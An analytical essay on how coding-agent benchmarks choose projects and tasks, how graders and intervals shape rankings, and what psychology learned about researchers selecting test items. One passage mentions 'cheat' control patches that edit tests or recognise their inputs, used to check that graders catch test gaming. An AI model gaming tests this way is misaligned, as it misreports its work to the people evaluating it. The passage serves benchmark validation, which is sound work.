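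SetUpAgent succeeded with 22% of the projects it tried for SWEE-Bench and 29% for SWA-Bench. Vergopoulos and colleagues inspected five of the failures, and in three of them the only documented way to run the tests involved Docker containers, which SetUpAgent couldn't handle. When Wang and colleagues ran SetUpAgent and their own installer on the same 2,377 pull requests, theirs produced 2.37 times as many working environments. SetUpAgent therefore failed on at least 58% of the pull requests for which their installer succeeded.

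Installers also do better with some programming languages than others. In SWE-Bench++, the success rate was 41% for Python, 27% for Java, 19% for Rust and 9.5% for C. The choice of language can also change which model scores highest. Wang and colleagues gave models ten attempts at each of 1,782 tasks. GPT-5 solved 43.6% of the Python tasks, compared with 34.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Sonnet solved 57.3% of the C and C++ tasks, compared with 30.8% for GPT-5. Across all languages, the two models were less than two percentage points apart.

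### Results on other projects

SWEE-Bench has 885 tasks from less popular projects than SWE-bench, with a median of 365 stars compared with about 16,000. SWE-bench consists of libraries, which other programs use, so SWA-Bench's 535 tasks focus on applications, which people run directly. The division isn't strict, since one of the 44 projects counted as applications is Pillow, an image-handling library. Vergopoulos and colleagues compared the tasks and ran agents on all of SWA-Bench and on a random sample of 535 tasks from each of the other two benchmarks. The success rates below are for AutoCodeRover, an open-source coding agent, with three models.

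| | SWE-bench | SWEE-Bench | SWA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words in the issue | 181 | 125 | 240 |
| Average files changed in the fix | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Average lines changed in the fix | 41 | 170 | 104 |
| Solved with GPT-4o mini | 8.2% | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| Solved with GPT-4o | 16.6% | 15.1% | 10.2% |
| Solved with Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6% | 12.9% | 10.8% |

The fixes in the new benchmarks are clearly more complex than those in SWE-bench. They change about twice as many files and two and a half to four times as many lines. The evidence for lower issue quality is weaker. The paper's abstract mentions lower quality and less detail, but the SWA-Bench issues are longer than those in SWE-bench and contain more code. They also overlap less with the reference solution, so they reveal less of it. The SWEE-Bench issues are shorter than those in SWE-bench and overlap slightly less with the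 solution, but are otherwise similar.

The preprint's abstract also gives a figure of "up to 40% lower agent success rates". This is the relative drop for one combination, AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o, whose success rate was 16.6% on SWE-bench and 10.2% on SWA-Bench. The difference is 6.4 percentage points, or 39% of the SWE-bench rate. The abstract of the version published at the ICML conference gives "up to 60%" without naming the agent or model. This figure is almost certainly relative too, since no agent in the preprint solved even 17% of the tasks in any of the three benchmarks.

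The "up to" figure is the largest drop, and other results changed much less. With GPT-4o mini, AutoCodeRover did about equally well on all three benchmarks, and OpenHands, another open-source agent, slipped only from 4.6% to 3.9%. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o mini shrank from 8.4 points on SWE-bench to 1.8 on SWA-Bench, so changing the projects greatly changed the comparison between the models. On SWEE-Bench, whose projects are the least popular, GPT-4o's score fell by only 1.5 points, which could be chance.

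It isn't clear why GPT-4o did so much worse on SWA-Bench. Vergopoulos and colleagues suspect contamination, because its success rate was 12.2% on tasks from before its training data ended and 7.2% on later ones. But this was the only significant difference among six such comparisons, and even 12.2% is well below 16.6%. They also found that, within each benchmark, a project's stars had no significant correlation with success, while success rates were lower on tasks that needed larger fixes. Popularity may therefore affect scores mostly through the kinds of tasks that popular projects supply.

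SWE-bench-Live shows a larger gap. Zhang and colleagues ran OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same way on both benchmarks, and it solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified but 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live. The new projects seem to explain little of this gap. Eight of the original SWE-bench projects are also in SWE-bench-Live, and the agent solved 23.0% of their new tasks, compared with 18.9% of the tasks from other projects. With 216 tasks involved, that 4-point difference could be due to chance, but it may understate the old projects' advantage because they are larger and so might be expected to be harder. Human screening, smaller fixes and memorised answers could all have raised the score on Verified.

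### How many projects a benchmark really has

A count of projects can mislead if most of the tasks come from two or three of them. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found that five of the benchmark's 12 projects supply over 80% of the tasks and the five smallest supply about 8%.

Brand and Denain also found that most of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified are simple. The developers who screened the benchmark estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. The reference solutions change an average of 5 lines in the first group and 14 in the second. The time estimates may be too low, since engineers who tried four of the "15-minute" tasks needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Brand and Denain attribute the simplicity to the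 filters, because pull requests that come with tests tend to fix small, isolated bugs and the human screening removed loosely defined issues. The screening also favoured tasks with short fixes, which average 11.6 lines in Verified, according to *BeyondSWE* (2026), and 41 in the full SWE-bench.

The *effective number of repositories* is a count that allows for unequal shares. If $p_k$ is the share of tasks from project $k$, it is

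$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}.$$

Five projects with equal shares give $N = 5$. If one has 60% and the other four have 10% each, the squared shares add up to 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40, so $N = 1/0.40 = 2.5$. The benchmark is about as concentrated as one split equally between two or three projects. Political scientists use the same formula to calculate the effective number of parties in a parliament.

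The formula also shows how much a score depends on which projects happened to be included. Suppose a model's success rate varies between projects with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the team draws its projects at random, with the shares fixed in advance. The draw then adds a variance of $\sigma^2 \sum_k p_k^2 = \sigma^2/N$ to the score. If $\sigma$ is 15 points, the draw alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 9.5 points when $N$ is 2.5 and about 1 point when $N$ is 240. Taking more tasks from the same projects in the same proportions does not reduce this variation.

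The published task counts give the following values.

| Benchmark | Projects | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12 | about 4 |
| SWA-Bench | 44 | 23 |
| SWE-bench-Live, first release | 93 | 27 |
| SWEE-Bench | 366 | 240 |

SWE-bench-Live has twice as many projects as SWA-Bench, but its effective number of projects is hardly higher, because 136 of its tasks come from one project, the package manager Conan, and another 102 from a tool for checking cloud configuration files. SWEE-Bench's tasks are spread much more evenly because its makers aimed for at most ten per project. But a high effective number doesn't remove selection bias. All 366 SWEE-Bench projects are downloadable Python packages, so the benchmark can't show how a model would do on a web application written in Java.

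With so few projects, even a large difference can be hard to confirm. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares two ways of running the model Qwen3.6 and includes an analysis that treats each project as one unit. On SWE-bench Verified, one set-up solved 17 percentage points more tasks than the other. It was ahead in six of 11 projects and tied in the other five. A deliberately crude test, which counted only which set-up led in each project and ignored the size of the lead, gave a p-value of 0.0625, just above the usual limit of 0.05. However, an interval for the difference, calculated by resampling whole projects, stayed well above zero.

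### Collections with the same label

Benchmarks differ in the kind of work they ask for as well as in the projects they use. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) compared 2,487 Python tasks from five public collections. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite consist mostly of bug fixes, while FEA-Bench, FeatBench and FeatureBench mostly ask for new features. The researchers measured each reference solution in three ways. "Spread" is how widely the change extends across the project's folders, "novelty" is the share of changed lines that are additions, and "centrality" combines how complex the changed code is, how often developers had recently edited it and how much other code is connected to it.

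Every pair of collections differed on at least two of the three measures. Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differed on all three, even though both consist of GitHub issues and the fixes that resolved them. They have no projects in common, which may explain part of the difference, but Verified also went through human screening. Several of the measures are proportions of the whole project, so the same fix counts as more spread out in a small project than in a large one.

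Among the feature collections, the construction rules seem to matter more. FeatBench accepted only changes that modified existing functions, without adding or deleting any. FeatureBench deleted working code and asked the agent to restore it, so nearly all of its reference solutions consist of additions.

Shayanfar and colleagues also ran three Claude and three Qwen models on every task, for a total of 14,922 runs. For all six models, the changes in successful runs tended to be less spread out and to affect code that was less central. The associations were weak to moderate (0.14 to 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and over half of the tasks came from FEA-Bench. Still, a team should expect higher scores if it picks projects where fixes are confined to a small part of the code.

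### Reasons to pick by hand

A team that knows a project well can check things that automated tests miss. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to assess the quality of agents' code. The agents often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it was, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. Judging this takes someone who knows what a project's maintainers would accept, and such people would be hard to find for the 3,971 projects in SWE-Bench++.

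Legal clearance is another reason to choose repositories by hand. An automatic rule can only filter public code by its licence, while a person can ask the owner for permission. Deng and colleagues, for example, included private commercial code in SWE-Bench Pro that no search of public projects would have found. The owners who agree may not be typical, but without them a benchmark would have no such code.

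Deliberate choice can also make the mix more even. *MemTrace* (2026) reports that DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, has 113 tasks from 91 repositories, including 34 in Python, 35 in TypeScript and 34 in Go. Such similar counts are unlikely to be accidental. A rule that takes whatever qualifies would probably have produced a less even mix, because installation rates alone differ so much between languages.

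Rare kinds of work may not appear in a benchmark unless somebody looks for them. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) presents 119 tasks from 98 repositories in 20 scientific fields, including chemistry, materials science and biology. Few specialised research programs have thousands of stars, so a popularity threshold would exclude most of them. The benchmark still has only one task in each of six fields, compared with 24 in chemistry, and one task is too few to show how well a model does in a field.

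## When the team writes the tasks

A team that writes its own tasks, instead of taking them from a project's history, can ask for a change that nobody has made yet, so no model can have memorised the answer. It can also write tests that accept any correct solution, which the tests written by a project's contributors often don't. And it can cover work that leaves no issue or pull request, such as explaining how a program behaves under load.

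In return, the team takes over four decisions that other people mostly make for a mined task.

| Decision | Mined task | Authored task |
|---|---|---|
| Which change to ask for | A user or contributor needed it | The author thinks of it |
| How much to put in the description | The user writes what they know | The author knows the solution and decides what to mention |
| What counts as correct | The project's tests decide | The author writes the tests and any other rules |
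| Which tasks to keep | The team applies general rules | Reviewers judge each task, often after seeing models' results |

Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues built *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (November 2026), a benchmark of 100 coding tasks, at Toptal, a company that runs a network of freelance specialists. Practising engineers chose code repositories they knew well. For each task, they wrote a change request (a "ticket") and supplied a reference solution and a grader.

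### Which change to ask for

The engineers applied to work in one of four areas: compilers and language tools, back-end systems and networking, databases and storage, and the infrastructure that keeps services running. These areas narrowed the benchmark before anyone had written a task, since they mostly exclude mobile apps, visual design and data analysis. Within them, the work is varied. The 100 tasks cover 87 projects and 11 programming languages, so the effective number of repositories must be between 35 and 79, compared with about 4 for SWE-bench Verified.

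An author could propose a change they had made or wanted in a public project, solve an old issue that was still open, or build on their own code. They could not use a bug that someone had already fixed in public. Of the 100 tasks, 98 were new changes to public projects, mostly to versions of the code from August or September 2026.

The authors also had a brief on what should make a task hard. It accepted four sources of difficulty:

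- combining information from several parts of the code
- real trade-offs, such as a speed-up that must not break something else
- conventions that a project follows without writing them down
- chains of work in which an early decision shapes the later steps

The brief encouraged authors to combine two kinds of work, such as concurrency and logging, because a task with only one kind is "usually too easy". Each of these demands is realistic, but engineers also do plenty of work of only one kind, and authors who followed the brief would have left much of it out. The reference solutions change a median of 471 lines, while those in SWE-bench Verified change an average of about 12.

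The mix of tasks can also affect which model comes first. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) presents 284 tasks that professional engineers wrote for Scale AI, using 18 repositories. The set has 124 questions about how a codebase works, 90 test-writing tasks and 70 tasks in refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. GPT-5.4 solved 43.5% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 41.9%, each running in its own company's coding tool. GPT-5.4 was 5.9 points ahead on writing tests, but Opus 4.7 was 4.3 points ahead on refactoring. If Scale AI had instead commissioned 60 test-writing tasks and 100 refactoring tasks, which would have been just as defensible a mix, the same success rates would have put the two models level.

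### How much to put in the ticket

Someone who has just solved a problem knows which details a model will need and which it is likely to overlook. Toptal's authors had to write what they wanted, not how to do it. They also could not make a task hard by withholding information. The brief ruled out relying on facts that appear nowhere in the repository, or accepting only one implementation without indicating it in the ticket. The tickets have a median length of 148 words and range from 39 to 768 words.

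Applying these rules takes judgement. A task can fairly depend on an unwritten convention if an agent could discover it from the code, but an author who has worked on the project for years will have trouble judging how easily a newcomer would notice it.

Scores can depend heavily on such details. GPT-5 solved a third as many SWE-Bench Pro tasks when Deng and colleagues left out the requirements and function names that their staff had added. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues revised a set of banking, consulting and legal tasks after models began giving several answers at once (*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, 2026). Some tasks had been too vague to have a single right answer. The team made one answer correct for each task, but put many of the clarifying details in emails, spreadsheets and other files that a model had to search.

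Scores rose overall, and the order changed below the leading model. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93% of its runs and Kimi K3 in only about 15%, although Kimi K3 did much better on a task when it searched. Putting the details in the instructions would probably have helped Kimi K3 more than Gemini. Bennett and colleagues changed the grading model at the same time, so the new order doesn't show the effect of the rewriting alone.

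### What counts as correct

An ExpertCrowd-SWE grader gives partial credit. It has a list of criteria, mostly automated tests that use the software's public interface so that they don't depend on how the agent wrote its code. Criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1. If a run scores $c_i$ on each criterion, from 0 to 1, its result is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if a gate fails,} \\ \min\left(\sum_i w_i c_i,\ \kappa\right) & \text{if a blocker fails but no gate does,} \\ \sum_i w_i c_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

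A "blocker" is a criterion that a solution must meet to earn full credit, and $\kappa$ is the highest score a solution can get without meeting that criterion. A "gate" is a condition such as leaving the project's own tests untouched. A solution that earns 0.9 on the criteria scores 0.9 if it passes all the blockers and gates, 0.6 if it fails a blocker with $\kappa = 0.6$, and 0 if it fails a gate. Authors chose the criteria, weights and blockers for their own tasks.

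Without blockers and gates, Claude Opus 5.5 would gain 3.7 points, Grok 4.6 would gain 2.9 and Qwen 3.8 Max would gain 1.2. Grok 4.6 would rise from seventh place to fifth by Vrdoljak and colleagues' own figures, although they write that the ranking would not change. The differences between Grok 4.6 and the models it would overtake are too small to be statistically meaningful, but the authors' rules can determine the order of models this close.

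Other teams have set stricter rules. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote for Cognition, a company that makes coding agents. One task requires a function that handles all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output is the same, but the code would break if someone later changed where the function sends its output. The maintainer who wrote the task made this a blocker, and failing a blocker brings the score to zero. Another maintainer might have asked for a small correction and merged the change.

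Teams have a good reason to check more than whether the code works, since METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggests that automatic scoring may overstate how well agents do in practice. But the choice of standard can change the ranking. Snorkel AI publishes two success rates for the same runs on its Senior SWE-Bench. The "basic" rate counts solutions that pass the tests, and the "tasteful" rate counts only those that also meet several standards of quality. Gemini 3.7 Flash has the highest basic rate at 44.2%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 41.1% and GLM-5.2 at 35.8%. The order reverses for the tasteful rate, with GLM-5.2 at 17.9%, GPT-5.4 at 16.8% and Gemini at 14.7%. The differences between the tasteful rates are small enough to be chance, but Gemini no longer has its 8-point lead over GLM-5.2.

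Raghavendra and colleagues compared several models in the same agent on the refactoring tasks in SWE Atlas. If only the tests counted, each of these models would pass 60% to 80% of the tasks. Each task also has a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria such as whether the agent removed code that was no longer needed. The share of solutions that met all the compulsory criteria was about 15 to 40 percentage points lower.

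### Checking the graders

The ExpertCrowd-SWE team ran each grader on the reference solution, on the untouched repository and on a change that only added comments. The reference solution had to score exactly 1 and the other two had to score 0. Nearly half of the tasks also have "control patches", extra solutions that the grader must classify correctly. Of these tasks, 35 have a different but valid solution that must pass. A cheat that must fail, such as one that edits the tests or recognises their inputs, is included for 30, and 42 have a lazy attempt that must score low.

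These checks find graders that are broken or easy to fool. They are less likely to find a misunderstanding that the author repeated in the ticket, the solution and the grader, because all three would be consistent. An alternative solution might reveal it, but 65 tasks have none. A senior engineer reviewed every task, but could see the reference solution and the grader as well as the ticket. Dan and colleagues' check for SWE-Bench Pro V2 was more independent, because the second engineer worked from the text alone. Lu and colleagues had researchers solve a random subset of the FrontierCode tasks.

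On the hardest ExpertCrowd-SWE task, which concerns a compiler called CirC, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. The task may be too hard for them, or the grader may require something the ticket doesn't convey. The scores would look the same either way. The team plans to have an independent judge audit the graders on a sample of runs.

### Which drafts survive

Task authors first submitted a short draft with the exact version of the repository, the ticket and a plan for grading. A reviewer approved the draft or sent it back, and the authors built the task only after approval. Reviewers turned down drafts that were unreadable, told the agent how to do the work, relied only on an AI judge or posed a problem that the author had not solved.

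After approval, the author built the task and ran Claude Opus 5 on it five times. If every run scored zero, the author had to investigate, because a broken grader gives the same result as a very hard task. This check was sensible, but the runs also showed authors how a leading model did while they could still change the ticket and the grader. The senior engineers looked at model runs too, so selection was not independent of model results. The trial may also have made tasks look harder than they were, because it stopped each run after 100 steps. The final evaluation allowed 1,000, and the newer Opus 5.5 used a median of 160.

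The recorded reasons for rejecting finished tasks are mostly technical. They include four reference solutions that the author had never tested, three poor graders, two incomplete submissions and one impossible task. Another three tasks were rejected because they or their repositories were too small, which is a judgement about what belongs in the benchmark rather than a defect.

Thirty-nine experts helped write tasks, but the final 100 come from only 17 of them, about six each. Vrdoljak and colleagues don't say how many of the other 22 dropped out because of poor work and how many because their tasks were too easy. Removing poor work improves the benchmark, but removing easy tasks changes what it measures. Either way, the habits of 17 people affect every score, and tasks by the same author are not fully independent evidence.

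In the last step, the team selected tasks "for difficulty against current frontier models". The paper doesn't give the number of candidate tasks, the rule for choosing among them or the models whose results the team used. These details matter because filtering by model results can distort rankings as well as lower scores.

FrontierCode shows roughly how much such a step can lower a score. Lu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These figures imply scores of roughly 55% on the middle 50 and 87% on the easiest 50. The same maintainers wrote all the tasks under the same procedure, so a team could have reported almost any score between 13% and 87% by choosing which ones to keep.

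ExpertCrowd-SWE reports results only for the tasks that survived selection. The average score of 45.1% across its seven models therefore measures performance on deliberately hard tasks, not on the changes engineers ordinarily ask for. The paper also reports that on 80 tasks no model earned full credit in all five runs, which is also partly a result of the selection.

### What the intervals cover

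The team ran each of the seven models five times on every task, with one exception for Gemini, and published two kinds of 95% interval. One accounts for random variation in which tasks the benchmark includes, and the other accounts only for variation between runs on the same tasks.

| Model | Score | Interval for the choice of tasks | Interval for rerunning | Runs with full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
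| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | ±4.7 | ±1.9 | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | ±5.5 | ±1.5 | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | ±3.7 | ±0.4 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | ±4.3 | ±1.5 | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | ±3.3 | ±1.4 | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | ±3.7 | ±1.4 | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | ±3.5 | ±1.2 | 1.0% |

The intervals for the choice of tasks are two to ten times wider than those for variation between runs. A leaderboard that shows only the variation between runs therefore makes its scores look much more certain than they are. Vrdoljak and colleagues deserve credit for putting the wider interval first.

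Even the wider interval covers only sampling error. It is described as showing how far a score would move on "a different but equally reasonable set of tasks", but it accounts only for sets written by similar authors under the same brief and put through the same selection. A team with another brief could produce an equally reasonable set that gives a score far outside the interval.

A few tasks can decide first place. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 9.7 in a task-by-task comparison. The two models differ by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, and Opus 5.5 is ahead on eight of them. With 100 tasks, replacing one that Opus 5.5 wins by 40 points with one that GPT-6 Astra wins by 40 narrows the gap by 0.8 points, so five such replacements would put GPT-6 Astra ahead.

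How the team treated unfinished runs could matter almost as much. It discarded and repeated runs that reached the step or output limit, including 27 by Opus 5.5 and none by GPT-6 Astra. Counting them as failures might have lowered Opus 5.5's score by about 3 points. Its lead of 20.8 points over Claude Fable 5.1 is much safer, with an interval from 16.9 to 25.3.

### The comparison with DeepSWE

DeepSWE also consists of tasks that people wrote for the benchmark, but its graders only pass or fail a solution. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all score between 71.4% and 72.3% on DeepSWE. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is 0.9 points there and 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Among the seven models, DeepSeek ranks third on DeepSWE and sixth on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Vrdoljak and colleagues interpret these results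 as showing that ExpertCrowd-SWE resolves differences that existing leaderboards do not, although they call the comparison "indicative rather than controlled". Another possibility is that the two sets of tasks select for different things.

Random variation in the DeepSWE scores can't explain the contrast. The usual margin of error for a score of 72% on its 113 tasks is about 8 points. Variation of that size could hide a difference of 5 points, but hardly one of 35. If the two benchmarks contained similar tasks, most of the gap should have appeared on both.

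The paper's reading could still be right if DeepSWE has few tasks of medium difficulty. All four models might solve the same 72% of its tasks and fail the rest because they are far too hard. A benchmark with more tasks in between would then show differences between the models that DeepSWE can't. But if each model solves a different 72%, the models have different strengths, and which one looks better depends on the mix of tasks. Comparing the models' results on each DeepSWE task would help show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't do this.

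Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest that partial credit contributes to the wider spread, but this accounts for only some of it. If only runs with full credit count, the four models score 26.6%, 23.4%, 3.8% and 3.0%, still a span of 23.6 points.

The set-up could explain more. DeepSWE gives every model the same single tool for running commands, while ExpertCrowd-SWE gives each model the kind of tools its provider supports. Two sets of results on the SWE Atlas codebase questions show how large such effects can be. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* reports 60.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports 43.3% on the same 124 questions. Mercor, which supplies expert-written tasks, used a much simpler agent, limited to 250 steps and one hour according to its *Benchmarking methodology*. Both used Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge.

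Mercor also wrote 50 new tasks for this part of SWE Atlas. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 53.5% to 48.9% on Scale AI's questions but lost by 36.7% to 43.3% on Mercor's. This reversal would fit the two teams favouring different kinds of question, but there are other explanations. With only 50 tasks, the margin of error on each Mercor score could be as much as 14 points. Scale AI's questions and answers are public, so DeepSeek may have been trained on them. According to Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data*, the company licenses other expert-written tasks to AI developers for training, so their models may have been trained on tasks in a similar style.

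The evidence supports a limited version of the paper's claim, that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are much better than DeepSeek on the ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks in this set-up. It doesn't show that DeepSWE failed to detect a general difference in coding ability, because different tasks and tools would explain the results at least as well.

### What outsiders can check

Toptal published 24 of the 100 tasks, with their environments, graders and results. Anyone can run a model on these tasks and judge whether the graders are fair. Outsiders have to rely on the paper's description of the other 76, which Toptal keeps private so that models can't train on them. Toptal also compared all 100 tasks with nearly 500,000 task records from 93 public datasets and found no duplicates. Outsiders do know a good deal about the instructions, because the paper describes the authors' brief and the reasons for rejecting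 drafts.

Scale AI's *SWE-Atlas QnA* contains all 124 of SWE Atlas's codebase questions with their reference answers, and Raghavendra and colleagues also released the benchmark's test-writing and refactoring tasks. But they withheld the full authoring manual because it contains "proprietary operational procedures", so a reader can't tell which kinds of question task writers were told to look for or avoid.

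When a task is public, readers can at least dispute its author's judgment. One SWE Atlas question asks why an email program sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 ran the program, reproduced the fault and traced the replies correctly, but it failed because the rubric also required it to test a reply that matched no contact. Scale Labs made the questions vague on purpose, and an answer must satisfy every item in the rubric, so results depend heavily on what the author considers a complete answer. Three experts reviewed each rubric, and the team removed items that at least two of them rejected. Readers who still find an item unfair can delete it and recalculate the scores.

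Open tasks also make it easier to see how much of a benchmark is new. Experts wrote the problem statements and rubrics for the SWE Atlas refactoring tasks, but the reference solutions come from pull requests that the projects had already merged, so a model could have seen them in training. Raghavendra and colleagues compared successful answers with the reference solutions and found no clear sign of copying. On average, between a third and a half of the lines an answer added were also in the reference.

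*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) discusses CursorBench, which the maker of the coding tool Cursor built from real sessions and did not publish. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that its tasks favour the company's own agent. The Tencent team released all the tasks, tests and reference solutions for its own benchmark.

Even a complete set of published tasks doesn't show what the team left out. Rejected drafts would give some evidence of that. Vrdoljak and colleagues don't say how many candidate tasks they had, and Scale Labs says it filtered out tasks with inadequate rubrics but not how many.

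## What psychology found when researchers chose their own test items

Psychology experiments, like benchmarks, depend on a limited number of items, such as words to recognise or questions to answer. The researcher who picks them usually has a theory about the result. Some psychologists have run experiments on the choice of items itself, which AI researchers have seldom done.

### Choosing among matched words

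Many experiments on reading compare how fast people recognise two kinds of word, such as emotional and neutral ones. People recognise common words faster, so researchers match the two lists for how often their words occur in ordinary text. But many words have nearly the same frequency, so researchers still have to choose among them.

Kenneth Forster tested whether researchers know enough to bias their choice of test items. In *The Potential for Experimenter Bias Effects in Word Recognition Experiments* (2000), he showed experimenters pairs of words matched for frequency and asked which word people would recognise faster. They did better than chance, so they knew something about the words beyond their frequency.

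Even a weak ability of this kind could create an effect where none exists. Suppose a researcher expects people to recognise emotional words faster than neutral ones, when there is no difference. For each place in each list, she chooses between two equally frequent words whose recognition times differ by $d$ milliseconds, and her hunch about which is faster is right with probability $p$. If she picks the word that seems faster for the emotional list and the one that seems slower for the neutral list, the lists will differ on average by $(2p-1)d$. With $d = 30$ and $p = 0.6$, that is 6 milliseconds. Longer lists won't shrink this difference, just as a larger benchmark won't remove bias in how its tasks were chosen. She may not notice what she is doing, because a word can just feel like a good example, and a table showing that the lists match on frequency would not reveal the bias.

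Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues (2019), in *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, measured how much the choice among matched words can matter. They had results for 1,081 words from 94 people who typed what they heard through background chatter. For each of three properties, including how common a word is, they searched these results for the lists of 50 words that would make the property look most helpful or most harmful. They succeeded in both directions every time, so the same data could suggest that common words are easier to recognise or that they are harder.

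An honest researcher wouldn't choose words after seeing the results, so they also had a program make 5,000 random selections for each property that followed the matching rules. Common words were significantly easier to recognise in 73% of the selections, and words with many similar-sounding neighbours were significantly harder in 54%. For the third property, clustering, earlier studies had reported that words are harder to recognise when more of their neighbours also sound like each other. Only 105 of the 5,000 selections gave a significant effect of clustering, and in 64 of those it made words easier to recognise. The full set of words showed no effect of clustering.

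This doesn't mean that the earlier researchers favoured words that suited their theory. They may have had unlucky lists, and they used different dictionaries to count neighbours. But each of their experiments relied on one pair of lists, so readers couldn't see what other lists would have shown.

### Repeating an experiment with the same words

In 1975, Alan Baddeley and colleagues made two lists of ten words. The lists had equal numbers of syllables and speech sounds, but the words in one list took longer to say. People remembered the quicker words better, and other researchers replicated this "word-length effect" many times with the same lists.

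*Set Size and the Orthographic/Phonological Neighbourhood Size Effect in Serial Recognition* (Guitard, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports that no set of words other than the 1975 one has produced the effect. It describes four experiments by Neath and colleagues (2003) that differed only in the words. The experiment with the 1975 words reproduced the effect, and the three with other words did not. The result was presumably caused by some peculiarity of the original lists other than how long the words take to say. The many replications had tested whether the effect held for new people, but not for new words.

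Balancing a large pool of words doesn't fully solve the problem. In 2022, Tse and Altarriba reported that people remembered concrete words with positive meanings better than those with negative meanings. The positive and negative words were equally common on average, but everyone received the same ten lists. Four of the five lists with the most common words were positive, and four of the five with the least common were negative. Guitard and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same words but drew new lists at random for each person, and the effect disappeared.

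Using new word lists can also restore an effect. People usually remember words with many neighbours better, but Greeno and colleagues found the reverse when they gave everyone the same small set of words. Guitard and colleagues then drew a different small set for each person and found the usual advantage again. With dozens of sets in one experiment, the peculiarities of any one set have little influence on the average.

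### Questions that researchers chose and questions drawn at random

Research on overconfidence gives the clearest comparison between items that researchers chose and items drawn at random. In a typical experiment, people answer two-choice questions and say how confident they are, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Overconfidence is their average confidence minus the percentage they got right. By 1990, psychologists had found overconfidence so often that many considered it a basic flaw in human reasoning.

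Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, suggested that the questions were partly responsible for people's overconfidence. People who don't know an answer rely on clues that usually work. For example, someone asked which of two German cities is larger might pick the one with a football team in the top division. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, this clue was right in 91% of the pairs where only one city had such a team. Someone who felt about 91% sure when using it would therefore be well calibrated on randomly drawn pairs.

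But people who write quiz questions like surprising answers. They might ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong (it's Rome). They are unlikely to ask the same about Berlin and Rome. Their questions therefore include too many exceptions, and the usual clues fail more often than people expect.

To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. The first had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. For the second, they listed all 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, drew 25 at random and asked which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. Students were overconfident by 13.8 points on the first set and underconfident by 0.9 points on the second. A second experiment, with 97 new students and a new random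 draw of 21 cities, gave similar results.

The researchers also tried two standard remedies in the first experiment. They warned half of the students about overconfidence and offered half of them a prize for the best performance. The warning made no difference, and the prize slightly increased overconfidence. Changing how the questions were selected had a much larger effect than either.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) later combined the available studies of this kind in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*. They counted a set of questions as representative if its makers had defined a natural class, such as all the countries in the world, and drawn from it at random, and as selected otherwise. The table shows the averages from their review and the two 1991 experiments.

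| Study | Questions | Correct | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, first experiment | Selected | 52.9% | 66.7% | 13.8 |
| | Random | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 |
| 1991, second experiment | Selected | 56.2% | 71.6% | 15.4 |
| | Random | 75.3% | 78.1% | 2.8 |
| 2000 review | Selected (95 sets) | 64% | 73% | 9 |
| | Random (35 sets) | 72% | 73% | 1 |

In the review, people were equally confident on selected and random questions but got fewer of the selected ones right. The review counted sets with poorly described methods as selected. Some of these may have been close to random, so the true difference could be larger. But the studies differed in many ways besides the choice of questions, and Juslin and colleagues advise caution about cause and effect. They also had a theory to defend, and their own laboratory had produced 17 of the 35 random sets. They worked in Sweden, though,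 and selected and random sets also differed in studies from other countries.

### Whether difficulty explains the difference

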